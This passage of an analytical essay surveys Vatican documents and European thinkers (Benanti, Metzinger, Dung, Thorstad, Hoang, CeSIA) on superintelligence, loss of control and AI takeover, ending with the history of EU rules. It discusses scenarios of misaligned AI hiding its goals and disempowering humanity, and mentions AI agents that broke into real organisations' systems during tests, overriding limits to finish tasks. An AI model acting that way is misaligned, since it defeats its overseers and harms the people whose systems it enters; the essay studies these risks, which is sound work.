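Two Vatican departments brought these ideas together in *Antiqua et Nova* (Vatican 2025), a doctrinal note that Francis approved in January 2025. The German social ethicist Filipović, in an essay also titled *Antiqua et nova*, describes it as a summary of what popes and Vatican authorities had already said. The note distinguishes two uses of the word "intelligence". Human intelligence belongs to the whole person, including the body, the emotions and the moral sense, while engineers define intelligence in AI by results. It concludes that people should regard AI not as "an artificial form of human intelligence but as a product of it".

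Floridi could accept most of this, but he calls worry about superintelligence laughable, and the Vatican does not. According to the note, AI systems pursue goals that people have given them, but people's ability to keep control of them "may effectively diminish" as models learn more independently. This mild statement of the loss of control problem does not assume that machines can think.

The strongest passage is in the part on war. After repeating Francis's demand that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being", the Vatican calls it a small step from machines that kill precisely to machines capable of large-scale destruction. It reports that some researchers therefore see an "existential risk" to the survival of "entire regions or even of humanity itself", and says this danger "demands serious attention". Bostrom has a similar fear, but the machine he describes could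 start with a harmless goal and no weapons.

The next paragraph ranks this danger below the misuse of AI by malicious people, which it calls the "more immediate and pressing concern". The reason given is that past atrocities show what people do with power, while AI's future abilities are unpredictable. The note also mentions superintelligence, saying that some researchers expect it and others fear it, but does not judge how likely it is.

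### The appeals that Benanti signed

Benanti went further than the note in the second half of 2025. The Fratelli Tutti Foundation, a Vatican charity, invited a group of experts to write an appeal to Leo XIV, which they drafted together in the Vatican, according to one participant (LeggeZero, in *Our Appeal for the Future of AI (and Humans)*). *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* (2025), dated Rome, 12 September, lists 18 drafters, with Benanti as scientific coordinator. They include Russell, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, as well as Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who has exposed racist and sexist material in training data. The appeal is unusual because people from AI safety and AI ethics seldom write anything together.

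Its eleven principles are much stricter than the Rome Call's. The document calls it "morally unacceptable" to build uncontrollable systems or to delegate too many decisions to AI, and says the law should prohibit both. It would prohibit developing superintelligence without broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and clear public consent. It also calls for a binding treaty and an independent body with the power to enforce it.

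Benanti then signed the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, which sets nearly the same two conditions. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) covered its release on 22 October, and Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* names him among the signatories. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin 2026), quotes Russell describing the statement as a proposal to require adequate safety measures rather than a ban "in the usual sense".

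In December Benanti made the case under his own name in *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, often in the words of the September appeal. He writes that an algorithm cannot possess "the breath of life" and that computation probably cannot produce subjective experience. One reader objected in the comments that even if people have souls and machines do not, nobody knows what souls do, so the difference sets no limit on what machines can achieve. The reader is right, but Benanti's argument does not depend on such a limit. He fears "a new, lifeless authority", and something lifeless can still have power over people. That authority could arise suddenly, if a system escapes control, or gradually, if people hand over one decision after another to systems that work as intended.

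### Leo XIV's encyclical

The Pope's own view remained unclear after Benanti's article. Wiaterek wrote in *Vatican Request for Information on the State of AI* that many in the AI safety community were still waiting for an official document, because papal approval could give them leverage with governments. Leo's public statements gave them some reason for hope. In May 2025 he had told the cardinals that he chose his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the industrial revolution, and that AI now raised new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour. That July, according to the Vatican City State's *Facing Global Challenges*, he appealed to a UN summit on AI in Geneva for careful discernment so that AI might become a tool for the common good.

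Leo signed his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, 135 years to the day after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*. The Vatican announced it ten days later in *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Encyclicals are among the most authoritative documents a pope issues, and rank well above a note like *Antiqua et Nova*. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo calls for regulation, opposes letting machines make lethal decisions in war, and criticises the race for more powerful algorithms. He does not discuss superintelligence or the loss of control over a misaligned system.

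Levin, in *Pope Leo's First AI Encyclical*, found it notable that the encyclical omitted artificial general intelligence and catastrophic risk, because the Vatican had mentioned both the year before. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, considered the silence on existential risk a worse flaw than Leo's treatment of work. The harshest review, Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026), compared the encyclical to an AI ethics paper from 2022. Transformer's publisher receives donations from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, but Levin and Häggström noticed the same omission.

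Benanti defended the encyclical in *Nature* as "a diagnosis of who governs AI and on whose behalf", according to Zeale's *Pope Leo's encyclical deserves serious attention from the scientific community*. That reading explains why Leo concentrates on the power of companies and states, but not why he leaves out a danger that Benanti had asked governments to act on a few months earlier. Still, Leo has not withdrawn *Antiqua et Nova*, and he may return to the subject. The day after signing the encyclical, he set up a commission on AI that brings together seven Vatican institutions, according to Spadaro's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026).

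Some of the encyclical's admirers have gone further than Leo. In July 2026 a meeting of Nobel laureates and other experts on papal land at Castel Gandolfo adopted the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). It calls for a "coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development" and for governments not to permit fully automated self-improvement by AI systems unless people can monitor and halt it. More than 200 people signed, Angelus News reported, and Cardinal Baldassare Reina, the Pope's vicar for Rome, spoke at the ceremony. The declaration is not a Vatican document and does not commit Leo to a slowdown.

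### The argument from human dignity

The argument that runs through the Vatican documents and Benanti's article has four steps.

1. Every person has a worth that does not depend on abilities or usefulness.
2. A decision to kill, imprison or abandon someone respects that worth only if a person judges the case and answers for the judgement.
3. A machine can choose between options, but it has no conscience and cannot answer for anything.
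4. Leaving such a decision to a machine therefore wrongs the person concerned, even when the machine chooses well.

The argument doesn't depend on the probability of disaster, so a sceptic about superintelligence can accept it as readily as a believer. But following it can lead to more wrong decisions. Suppose judges wrongly refuse release to 100 out of 1,000 prisoners, and a program would wrongly refuse only 60. Someone who considers only outcomes would let the program decide. Benanti would at most let the judges consult it, and if they ignored good advice, up to 40 more people would wrongly stay in prison.

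The argument depends heavily on its second step, which *Antiqua et Nova* supports by quoting Francis's warning that algorithms must not exclude mercy, forgiveness and the hope that people can change. A nonreligious reader could accept this too, since a prisoner arguably has a claim to be heard by someone capable of mercy. It is less clear that a patient has a similar claim when a program allocates hospital beds more fairly than tired doctors do.

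If a superintelligence governed the world kindly and competently, so that nobody died and nobody was poor, Bostrom's argument about catastrophe would give no reason to object, except that people might be mistaken about the machine. Benanti would still object, because the machine would be a master rather than a tool.

But dignity alone does not justify a ban on building superintelligence. The argument from dignity rules out handing certain decisions to machines, and a laboratory could in principle build a superintelligence and use it only as an adviser. To justify a ban on building it, Benanti must also argue that people might lose control of the machine and fail to keep it in that role. The two appeals he signed would lift the prohibition once scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public consented, whereas no scientific finding could remove an objection based only on dignity.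 Benanti therefore relies on the catastrophe argument more than his religious language suggests, though he leaves the burden of proof with the developers, as the German philosopher Hans Jonas did in his ethics of responsibility.

### Whether dignity can rank risks

A biased welfare program and a model that could help someone make a biological weapon both threaten human dignity, but that principle does not show which one a government with few inspectors should check first. The eleven principles of the September appeal have the same problem, since they list human control, monopolies and water use in no order of importance. A reader who commented on the review in Transformer put the complaint in practical terms, asking whether the head of an AI company would rather receive an encyclical about data sovereignty and water or one that demands independent tests before every release.

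A defender of the Catholic position can reply that dignity sets limits, and limits do not compete as spending projects do. A parliament can forbid autonomous weapons and social scoring in the same law without deciding which is worse. Limits also rule out trading a living person's rights for a tiny reduction in extinction risk, the kind of calculation AlgorithmWatch objects to. When priorities are unavoidable, Catholic ethics relies on prudence, the practical judgement of particular cases, which can consider a harm's size and likelihood. The Vatican used this judgement in *Antiqua et Nova* when it ranked misuse above the theoretical risks.

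This is a good answer for someone drafting a law. It helps less with enforcement, since an inspector examining border-control software cannot test a frontier model on the same day. And if Catholic thinkers rank the dangers by prudence, they need the same evidence about machines as everyone else. The Vatican made its ranking in January 2025, when it could still call AI's own dangers theoretical. Since then, AI agents have broken into the computer systems of real organisations during tests. These break-ins are far from a threat to human survival, but they are a reason to reconsider the ranking, which the Vatican could do without changing doctrine.

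## European philosophers and researchers who accept the argument

Benanti borrows the catastrophe argument without developing it, but other Europeans have developed their own versions, which differ from Bostrom's and from one another. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger imagines a superintelligence that would end humanity out of kindness, while Leonard Dung, also German, argues that a misaligned AI will take power by 2100. In France, the mathematician Lê Nguyên Hoang and the computer scientist El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi think that misaligned machines already choose what people read and watch.

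### Metzinger's benevolent superintelligence

Metzinger, who taught philosophy at Mainz, is best known for his theory that the self is a model the brain makes of its own organism. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, Metzinger (2017) imagines that engineers have solved the alignment problem and that there is a superintelligence that respects human interests and understands human values better than people do. He then describes how it would reason.

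1. People value happiness, but they think it more urgent to help someone who is suffering than to make a contented person happier.
2. Conscious creatures suffer far more than they notice, and their lives almost never reach even a neutral balance.
3. They fail to notice because evolution gave them an "existence bias", a drive to prolong their lives at almost any cost.
4. Nobody can suffer from not existing.

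Metzinger's machine concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth, and "decides to act benevolently". Anti-natalism is the view that coming into existence is bad for whoever does so. Its supporters generally reject killing and ask people to stop having children, so the machine might begin with gentle persuasion. Metzinger does not explain what the machine would do if people refused, though he expects they would declare war on it at once.

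Metzinger insists that his scenario is not a prediction and gives it no probability. It is useful because it separates extinction from misalignment. Bostrom's machine destroys people because its goal has nothing to do with them, whereas Metzinger's aims for their extinction because it takes their dislike of suffering more seriously than they do. If the scenario is coherent, a machine with good values could still threaten human survival.

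The reasoning is weakest where it relies on existence bias. Metzinger concedes that the second step may be false, and that meditation, new drugs or neurotechnology might make it false for humans, though wild animals would go on suffering. But if every statement that life is worth living counts as a symptom of bias, no one's testimony could show that the step is false. He also denies that there are moral facts, so all the machine can do is make people's intuitions consistent. The wish to go on living is one of the strongest of those intuitions, and Metzinger sets it aside mainly by calling it a bias.

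Gloor published *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment* on the blog of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on reducing suffering. The reply describes the machine as built to help people with ethical deliberation. On that reading, the danger depends on the machine's role, because people can reject an adviser's conclusions but not a ruler's.

### A ban on artificial suffering until 2050

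In *Artificial Suffering*, Metzinger (2021) calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims to produce artificial consciousness, which he terms "synthetic phenomenology", or knowingly risks producing it. This is his best-known demand, and it concerns a catastrophe that would happen to machines.

Metzinger argues that nobody should risk increasing the total amount of suffering without very good reasons. Evolution has already caused one "explosion" of suffering by producing countless animals with nervous systems. Conscious software could cause a second, because it can be copied and the copies might one day far outnumber humans. Since there is no good theory of consciousness, nobody can calculate this risk, and Metzinger considers it unethical to run an incalculable risk of that size. He also wants governments to fund research on suffering, so that they can lift, extend or refine the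 ban as knowledge improves.

A system can suffer, in his account, only if it meets four conditions:

- It is conscious.
- It has a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences a state as its own.
- Some of its states are ones that it wants to end.
- It cannot experience those states as mere representations, just as someone looking through a clean window does not see the glass.

Blocking any one of the four conditions would prevent suffering. For example, an engineer might build a robot that registers damage and avoids it but experiences the signal as data about a system, not as its own pain. Metzinger doesn't claim that the conditions together are enough for suffering, but he thinks people should give moral consideration to any system that meets them all, in case they are.

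*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) objects that Metzinger's argument rests on a category error, one it considers common in discussions of AI. The moratorium would also be difficult to enforce, because without a theory of consciousness, no inspector could tell which projects risk creating it. The word "knowingly" makes this worse, because a company that sincerely denies its models could be conscious would be free to continue, while a more careful company that admits the possibility would have to stop. Metzinger himself sees a related risk that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering might produce the first case of it.

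The ban would also do little to prevent a takeover, since nothing in the catastrophe argument requires a conscious machine.

### Metzinger at the European Parliament

Metzinger brought his concerns to Brussels on 19 October 2017, at a workshop on whether optimism about AI was rational, held by STOA, the European Parliament's panel for assessing science and technology. Boucher (2018) recounts in *New collection asks if we should fear artificial intelligence* that the American psychologist Steven Pinker opened with a lecture arguing that human life is getting better, and that four speakers responded. One of them, the computer scientist Peter Bentley, said that AI would never have the general intelligence to pose a significant threat to humanity, according to STOA (2017). Olle Häggström explained Bostrom's two theses, including why almost any goal would lead a clever machine to adopt the goal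 of surviving. He later complained that only minutes afterwards Pinker had proposed simply not building machines with that goal.

The four speakers set out their positions in *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (2018), a STOA study for the European Parliament. Metzinger's chapter makes 15 recommendations. He considers a "race to the bottom" the problem least likely to be solved, because companies can move research to countries with lax safety rules, much as they move profits to avoid tax. He therefore recommends that the Union write a European charter on AI at once and start work on a global one. He also wants it to ban research on offensive autonomous weapons and on synthetic phenomenology within its territory. Other recommendations cover basic income, retraining and ways to make lawmaking faster.

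His discussion of loss of control left open the question of when it would be rational to abandon a line of research altogether. One example he gave was research that could lead to self-improving systems "not reliably aligned with human values" (in the English text). He cited as a precedent the influenza researchers who had voluntarily paused experiments that could make the H5N1 virus more transmissible. But none of the 15 recommendations would prohibit superintelligence.

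The chapter ends with a principle from the Effective Altruism Foundation in Berlin, that expensive precautions can be worthwhile even against unlikely dangers if enough is at stake. Metzinger and Gloor had both helped write the paper it comes from, so this part of the German debate was connected to the AI safety community from the start. In an expanded version of the chapter, *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter*, Metzinger admits that he cannot honestly expect most of his goals to be achieved in time. By then he had served on the European Commission's expert group on AI and publicly criticized its approach.

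### Dung's five premises

Where Metzinger offers a thought experiment, Dung offers a proof whose premises critics can attack one at a time. Dung (2024), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, complains that most of the case for extreme risk had appeared in blog posts and reports, which gave academic critics no clear target. By disempowerment he means a condition in which humanity can never again determine its own future, as chimpanzees cannot now. He considers extinction its most likely form. The argument runs:

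1. By 2100, people will be able to build AI capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If they are able to build it, they will.
3. If they build it, some of it will be misaligned.
4. If some of it is misaligned, some of that will try to disempower humanity.
5. If a capable AI tries, humanity will be disempowered by 2100.

The first premise does not require superintelligence. Dung thinks an AI could be capable enough if it surpassed people only in fields that confer power, such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy, because its developers could run hundreds of thousands of copies that share information almost instantly and never tire. He expects progress to continue because models have improved as developers made them larger, and he cites a forecast that the computing power available for training will grow about ten-billion-fold between 2025 and 2100. He allows that a nuclear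 war or a similar disaster could prevent further progress.

The second premise rests on economic incentives, military rivalry and the spread of knowledge. Hardware gets cheaper and algorithms are hard to keep secret, so many groups will later be able to do what one laboratory can do today, and some of them will underestimate the danger. Treaties have limited nuclear weapons, but AI would be harder to control this way because nuclear weapons require large, visible projects and bring no economic growth.

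In support of the third premise, Dung argues that designers would have to get such a machine's goals right on the first attempt, because trial and error cannot correct a machine that has already taken control. A very capable system might also hide its goals from its designers. Dung rejects Müller and Cannon's reply that a system with general intelligence would also have reasonable goals.

The fifth premise is almost true by definition, because Dung calls an AI capable of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed whenever it tried. This makes the first premise much harder to establish, since a machine with only a fair chance of succeeding would not count as capable.

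Readers can use the argument to make their own estimate. Suppose someone gives the first premise a probability of 80%, gives each of the next three steps an 80% chance of following from the one before, and treats the fifth as certain. The result is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. If the same person gives the fourth step only a 10% chance, the result falls to about 5%. That is still alarming, but the estimate depends heavily on how likely a misaligned machine is to seek power over everyone.

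### Would a misaligned machine seek that much power?

Dung defends the fourth premise with Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. He adds that a sufficiently capable machine could take power with little loss to itself, so one that optimises for a misaligned goal will take it once it is confident of success. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) notes that some philosophers have recently begun to dispute this kind of reasoning.

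The most detailed objection comes from David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University. His *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) distinguishes three claims that are easy to confuse: that power would help many agents reach their goals, that many agents will therefore pursue power, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Dung's version of instrumental convergence includes only the first claim, but his conclusion depends on the third. As an example, Thorstad says that money would serve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

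He adds that misalignment comes in degrees. A machine that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but harmless. Misalignment supports the fourth premise only if the machine cares so little about human freedom, or so much about something else, that it would accept humanity's ruin. No known experiment has shown misalignment that extreme, and many involve very simple systems, such as an agent that learned to collect keys and ignored the chests they opened.

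Thorstad is right that an AI would not necessarily pursue something just because it is useful. Dung partly concedes this when he considers whether an AI might have a "messy" mind like a human's, with many competing drives, some of which would restrain it. He replies that present training methods may instead produce strict optimisers, since reinforcement learning rewards a system for raising a single score. Much of the dispute is therefore about what training produces, and the strength of the premise depends on the evidence about that.

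Thorstad's own evidence about language models is thin. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave good moral reasons. This shows that the model could identify the right answer, but Dung had already argued that a machine might write excellent ethics papers without having any motive to act on them. The agents that broke into real organisations' computers during tests in 2026 are better evidence because they acted. They show that a system can override limits to complete a task, but they were not seeking lasting power over people, so they support the fourth premise only weakly.

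Dung could also point out that the premise needs only one such machine. If developers built 100 capable systems and each had an independent 1% chance of trying to take over, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one would try. Yet the other systems might help people stop it, and a machine that others can stop is not "capable" in Dung's strict sense. Having many systems therefore makes the fourth premise more plausible but the first less plausible. Dung discusses the hope that aligned AI could hold misaligned AI in check, but thinks it depends on too many optimistic assumptions.

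He mentions another route, in which a terrorist or a reckless group deliberately builds a machine to seize power. Thorstad's objection does not affect this route, and Dung's fourth premise does not cover it, because the machine would be doing what its makers wanted. In *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss the tension between the two dangers, which arises because a machine that reliably obeys its users is also a better tool for malicious ones.

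### The case against a race

Dung's view implies a policy of international agreement. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that governments should not race to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), even if they are likely to win. They define AGI as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. They argue that haste would increase the risks of takeover by a misaligned system, misuse by whoever controls an obedient one, preventive war by a rival afraid of losing, a cascade of social breakdowns, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. The arguments for these risks rest on different assumptions, so someone who rejects the takeover argument still has reasons not to race.

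They put the disagreement in the form of payoffs for two rival states. Only the order of the numbers matters.

| View | Neither races | Races while the rival does not | Stays out while the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In the first row a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and end up with 2 when they could have had 3. In the second row a state does better to hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, and to race if it expects its rival to race, so the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore want enforceable agreements on safe development, with penalties such as severe economic sanctions and ways to verify compliance. If the risks are too high, states could agree not to build AGI at all.

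They are less sure about deterrence, under which states would threaten to sabotage one another's most dangerous projects, because it could lead to nuclear escalation. They also admit that few concrete proposals for enforcement exist. Much of their optimism comes from their judgement in July 2025 that no real race had begun, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved freely between laboratories and countries. If that has changed, the second row of their payoff table favours racing too.

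### Hoang, El-Mhamdi and the algorithms already in use

Hoang and El-Mhamdi accept much of the reasoning about misalignment but apply it to systems already in use. They were researchers at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, when they published *Le Fabuleux Chantier* (2019), a book on making AI "robustly beneficial". EPFL's *In a new book, IC scientists draft a roadmap for beneficial AI* reports their view that algorithms that already influence daily life, such as YouTube's, pose urgent risks. YouTube said in 2018 that its recommendations accounted for more than 70% of the time people spent watching.

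On the Effective Altruism Forum, Hoang, posting as len.hoang.lnh, drew on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that a powerful optimiser can have any goal, however trivial. He argued that people who feared AGI should look first at the most sophisticated optimisers in existence, rather than worry only about future machines. Before ChatGPT, he thought these were recommendation systems, on which companies had spent enormous amounts of money and computing power. He later clarified that an algorithm's capability should not be judged by the simplicity of its task. To do well at even a simple-sounding task, such as keeping people watching, an algorithm needs a detailed model of what holds each viewer's attention.

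This version of the argument covers bad goals and great influence, but it leaves out resistance to control. YouTube's algorithm does not plan to prevent its own shutdown, and its owner could switch it off but has commercial reasons not to. The catastrophe Hoang fears is therefore closer to the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people can no longer agree on facts or govern themselves. Critics such as AlgorithmWatch also have less to object to in this version, because the harm is already happening and companies are responsible for it.

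Hoang's remedy is partly practical. He co-founded Tournesol, which Maisonneuve (2026), in *L'IA n'est pas sans danger*, describes as a collaborative alternative to existing recommendation systems. Contributors compare two videos and choose which one more people should see. The software combines their judgements and limits the influence of any single account, so that a troll farm cannot easily take over the rankings. Tournesol is a small working attempt to have a machine learn what many disagreeing people want, a problem that Metzinger and Dung discuss only in theory. But it remains tiny beside YouTube, and a better algorithm helps little if the largest platform has no reason to adopt it.

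Hoang and El-Mhamdi are more pessimistic about large models. In *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022), they and several colleagues argue that developers cannot make such models both highly accurate and secure while training them on huge amounts of varied data from unverified users, some of whom will lie or try to manipulate the result. Their argument supports stricter limits on deployment even for someone who thinks an AI takeover is impossible.

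### CeSIA and the call for red lines

The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) made AI safety an organised cause in France. People from EffiSciences, a French association that had been teaching students about catastrophic risks, founded the Paris non-profit in 2024. Its director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, had led EffiSciences' work on AI. CeSIA teaches, does technical research and advises policymakers. It regards the whole range of dangers as real, from misuse to loss of control.

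Its largest initiative so far is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which it organised with The Future Society, a policy group, and Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley. The Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2025. More than 200 prominent people signed at the launch, including the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the former Italian prime minister Enrico Letta. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on enforceable bans on certain AI behaviours and uses. Suggested examples included control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance, systems that copy themselves without permission, and systems that people cannot shut down.

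Governments can agree on a red line without agreeing about superintelligence, which gives it an advantage over the pause that the 2023 letter demanded. Someone worried about surveillance and someone worried about extinction can support the same list. But compliance can be hard to test. An inspector can check whether a government has connected an AI to its missiles, but a promise never to build a system that people cannot shut down depends on methods for detecting such a system beforehand. CeSIA has kept pressing for firmer commitments and criticised the French president's Paris Call in November 2026.

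### Laurent Alexandre and Nello Cristianini

Not everyone who believes in superintelligence calls for limits on AI. Laurent Alexandre, a French surgeon and entrepreneur who co-founded the health website Doctissimo, has told the French for years that machines will surpass them. In *La Guerre des intelligences* (2017), he warned that schools were preparing children for jobs that AI would do better, and he discussed embryo selection and brain implants as ways for people to keep up. *Ne faites plus d'études* ("Stop Studying", 2025), written with the economist Olivier Babeau, argues that conventional higher education is losing its value.

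Alexandre accepts the first step of the catastrophe argument, but he mainly fears a national and social disaster, in which France depends on American and Chinese machines and most of its citizens cannot compete. He therefore wants the country to adapt faster. But if machines will outperform people at almost every cognitive task, as he believes, better schooling can only delay the moment when people fall behind. Faster adaptation also does not help against a machine that no longer obeys anyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would add that a country that hurries because others are hurrying gives those others another reason to hurry.

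Nello Cristianini, an Italian computer scientist at the University of Bath, is closer to Hoang. He has written three books for the Italian publisher Il Mulino, *La scorciatoia* (2023), *Machina sapiens* (2024) and *Sovrumano* (2025), whose title means "superhuman". He argues that intelligence need not resemble human thought and that people have no reason to think theirs is the highest possible. He removes the main obstacle to taking superintelligence seriously because, unlike Floridi, he is willing to call a machine intelligent if it behaves effectively in new situations, whether or not it understands them as a person would.

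His conclusion about control is nevertheless moderate. The "shortcut" of his first title is the decision to let machines learn from statistical patterns in data instead of giving them explicit rules and theories. This made the machines useful but made the reasons for their outputs hard to inspect. He compares the result with "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story in which a charm grants wishes exactly as its owner words them, with terrible consequences. The English edition, *The Shortcut*, ends with a chapter called "Regulating, Not Unplugging". He argues that societies already depend too heavily on intelligent machines to switch them off, so they need laws that keep the machines open to inspection and their operators accountable. This policy suits machines that people can still correct, but it gives less guidance about whether to build one that they might be unable to correct, which is the decision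 that Dung and CeSIA want governments to make first.

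## How the question entered European Union law

Dung and the campaigners at CeSIA want governments to decide whether anyone may build a machine that people might be unable to correct. The European Union has not decided this. Its AI Act of 2024 lets companies train models of any power, but requires the makers of the largest ones to look for and reduce serious dangers, including loss of control. Lawmakers and experts in Brussels had been discussing loss of control since 2016 when the Act introduced this duty, and for several years they had cut back what earlier drafts said about it.

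### Parliament and "the survival of the species"

In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, a Socialist from Luxembourg, drafted a resolution on robots for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee. Most of the *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016) dealt with who should pay when a robot hurts someone. But in one recital, a clause in the preamble that gives reasons, Delvaux wrote that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades", and that if people did not prepare for this, it could challenge humanity's capacity "to control its own creation" and perhaps also "to ensure the survival of the species".

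Delvaux's own amendment, which appears in Parltrack's *Activities of Mady DELVAUX related to 2015/2103(INL)*, first replaced the few decades with "a long-term perspective" but kept the reference to the survival of the species. The recital that the full Parliament adopted, in the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), mentions only a possibility that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "in the long-term" and does not say why that would matter. Members adopted the resolution on 16 February 2017 by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*.

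Along with the frightening passages, members cut the draft's promise of "virtually unbounded prosperity" in the longer term and its allowance for robots that might become self-aware. They apparently wanted a sober text about the robots of 2017. They also strengthened some of the practical paragraphs. Delvaux had asked for research programmes with "short-term verification of the outcomes". In the adopted resolution, Parliament asked for research into long-term risks and opportunities, and for safety evaluations that comply with the precautionary principle, the rule in European law that protective action need not wait for scientific certainty about a harm. Parliament also called it essential that humans have control over intelligent machines "at all times".

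The resolution was not binding. Parliament cannot propose laws itself, so it used the resolution to ask the European Commission, the Union's executive, to do so. Hardly anyone discussed the missing clause about survival. The public argument was about the idea that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" liable for the damage they cause, which more than 150 experts opposed in an open letter in 2018.

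### Five principles become four

In June 2018 the Commission appointed 52 experts to write ethics guidelines for AI. The group included Floridi, Metzinger and Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who had helped to pay for research on existential risk. It also included people from Google, IBM, Bosch and other companies. The guidelines therefore had to be acceptable to Floridi, who ridicules fears of superintelligence, to Metzinger, who takes them seriously, and to several companies with products to sell.

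Floridi had brought a framework from AI4People, a project whose scientific committee he led. The project collected 47 principles from six earlier documents and reduced them to five. Four came from medical ethics, and Parliament had already named the same four in its robotics resolution. AI4People added a fifth, "explicability", which means that people can understand how a system works and know who is responsible for it.

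One of the six documents was the Asilomar AI Principles, a 2017 list from the Future of Life Institute that warns about self-improving AI systems. AI4People placed this warning under "do no harm", in the same paragraphs as privacy. This concern of the AI safety community thus reached Brussels partly through Floridi's own project, though only as one harm among many.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) adopted all five principles. The final guidelines of April 2019 have four.

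| AI4People, and the group's draft of December 2018 | The group's final guidelines |
|---|---|
| Beneficence ("do good") | No separate principle |
| Non-maleficence ("do no harm") | Prevention of harm |
| Autonomy | Respect for human autonomy |
| Justice | Fairness |
| Explicability | Explicability |

The loss of beneficence makes little difference to catastrophic risk, because a duty to prevent harm already gives any protection that a duty to do good would add. AI4People says on its website that the expert group adopted its framework and that the framework "underpins" the process that led to the AI Act. The first claim is nearly right, but the second overstates the framework's influence. The Act refers to the group's guidelines in its preamble but takes most of its mechanisms from the Union's product safety law, and nobody could derive the Act's rules for the largest models from the five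 principles.

### The passage on "longer-term concerns"

The experts agreed more easily on principles than on dangers. In the December draft, they said that a subsection called "Potential longer-term concerns" had been "highly controversial" among them, and they asked the public for help. Their three examples were artificial consciousness, machines that make their own moral judgements, and artificial general intelligence that improves itself without supervision. They wrote that the probability might be very low but the harm could in some cases be very high, so the Union should fund efforts to reduce the uncertainty.

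The footnotes contained stronger claims than the main text. One was a warning that conscious software could suffer on a large scale, which is Metzinger's argument almost word for word. According to another, a self-improving system might lose its alignment with human values "even if its designers carefully implemented them", because nothing guarantees that a goal survives repeated redesign. A document ordered by the Commission therefore contained a technical claim about misalignment five years before the AI Act.

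In the final guidelines, the group kept the heading but cut most of the content, including the explanation of how alignment might fail and the reference to suffering software. It now wrote that people could "hypothesize" long-term concerns, and moved the examples to a footnote, which adds that many consider them unrealistic. It asked for regular assessments instead of investment. The group also moved the passage, which had been in the draft's first chapter, on what makes AI ethical. Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* describes a final section of the last chapter that combines the concerns with examples of AI's opportunities.

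Metzinger thought the group had weakened its text rather than just reporting that its members disagreed. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, he recounts that he and Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando spent months drawing up "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. These included autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state and, in principle, AI that people can no longer understand and control. The group's chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, formerly of Nokia, then gently asked him whether they could take out the word "non-negotiable". Industry representatives, and members who wanted a "positive vision", later insisted on removing the phrase "red lines" too. By Metzinger's count, three of the lines were dropped entirely and the others became "critical concerns".

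Metzinger was an angry participant, but he was not the only source for this account. *Keine roten Linien*, a report by the German site netzpolitik.org, also says that industry members had the fixed principles removed. Olle Häggström had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group did not adopt. He shared Metzinger's disappointment and quoted his complaint that the substance on long-term risks "has been destroyed" (Häggström 2019). The December draft already had the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI", so the red lines were gone before the public saw any of the guidelines.

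Metzinger still called the result the best in the world on its subject. In extracts from the same article in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he dismisses the guiding idea of "trustworthy AI" as "conceptual nonsense", because only people can be trustworthy. The digital humanists in Munich would agree, but someone can hold this view and still fear losing control of machines.

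### A law about uses

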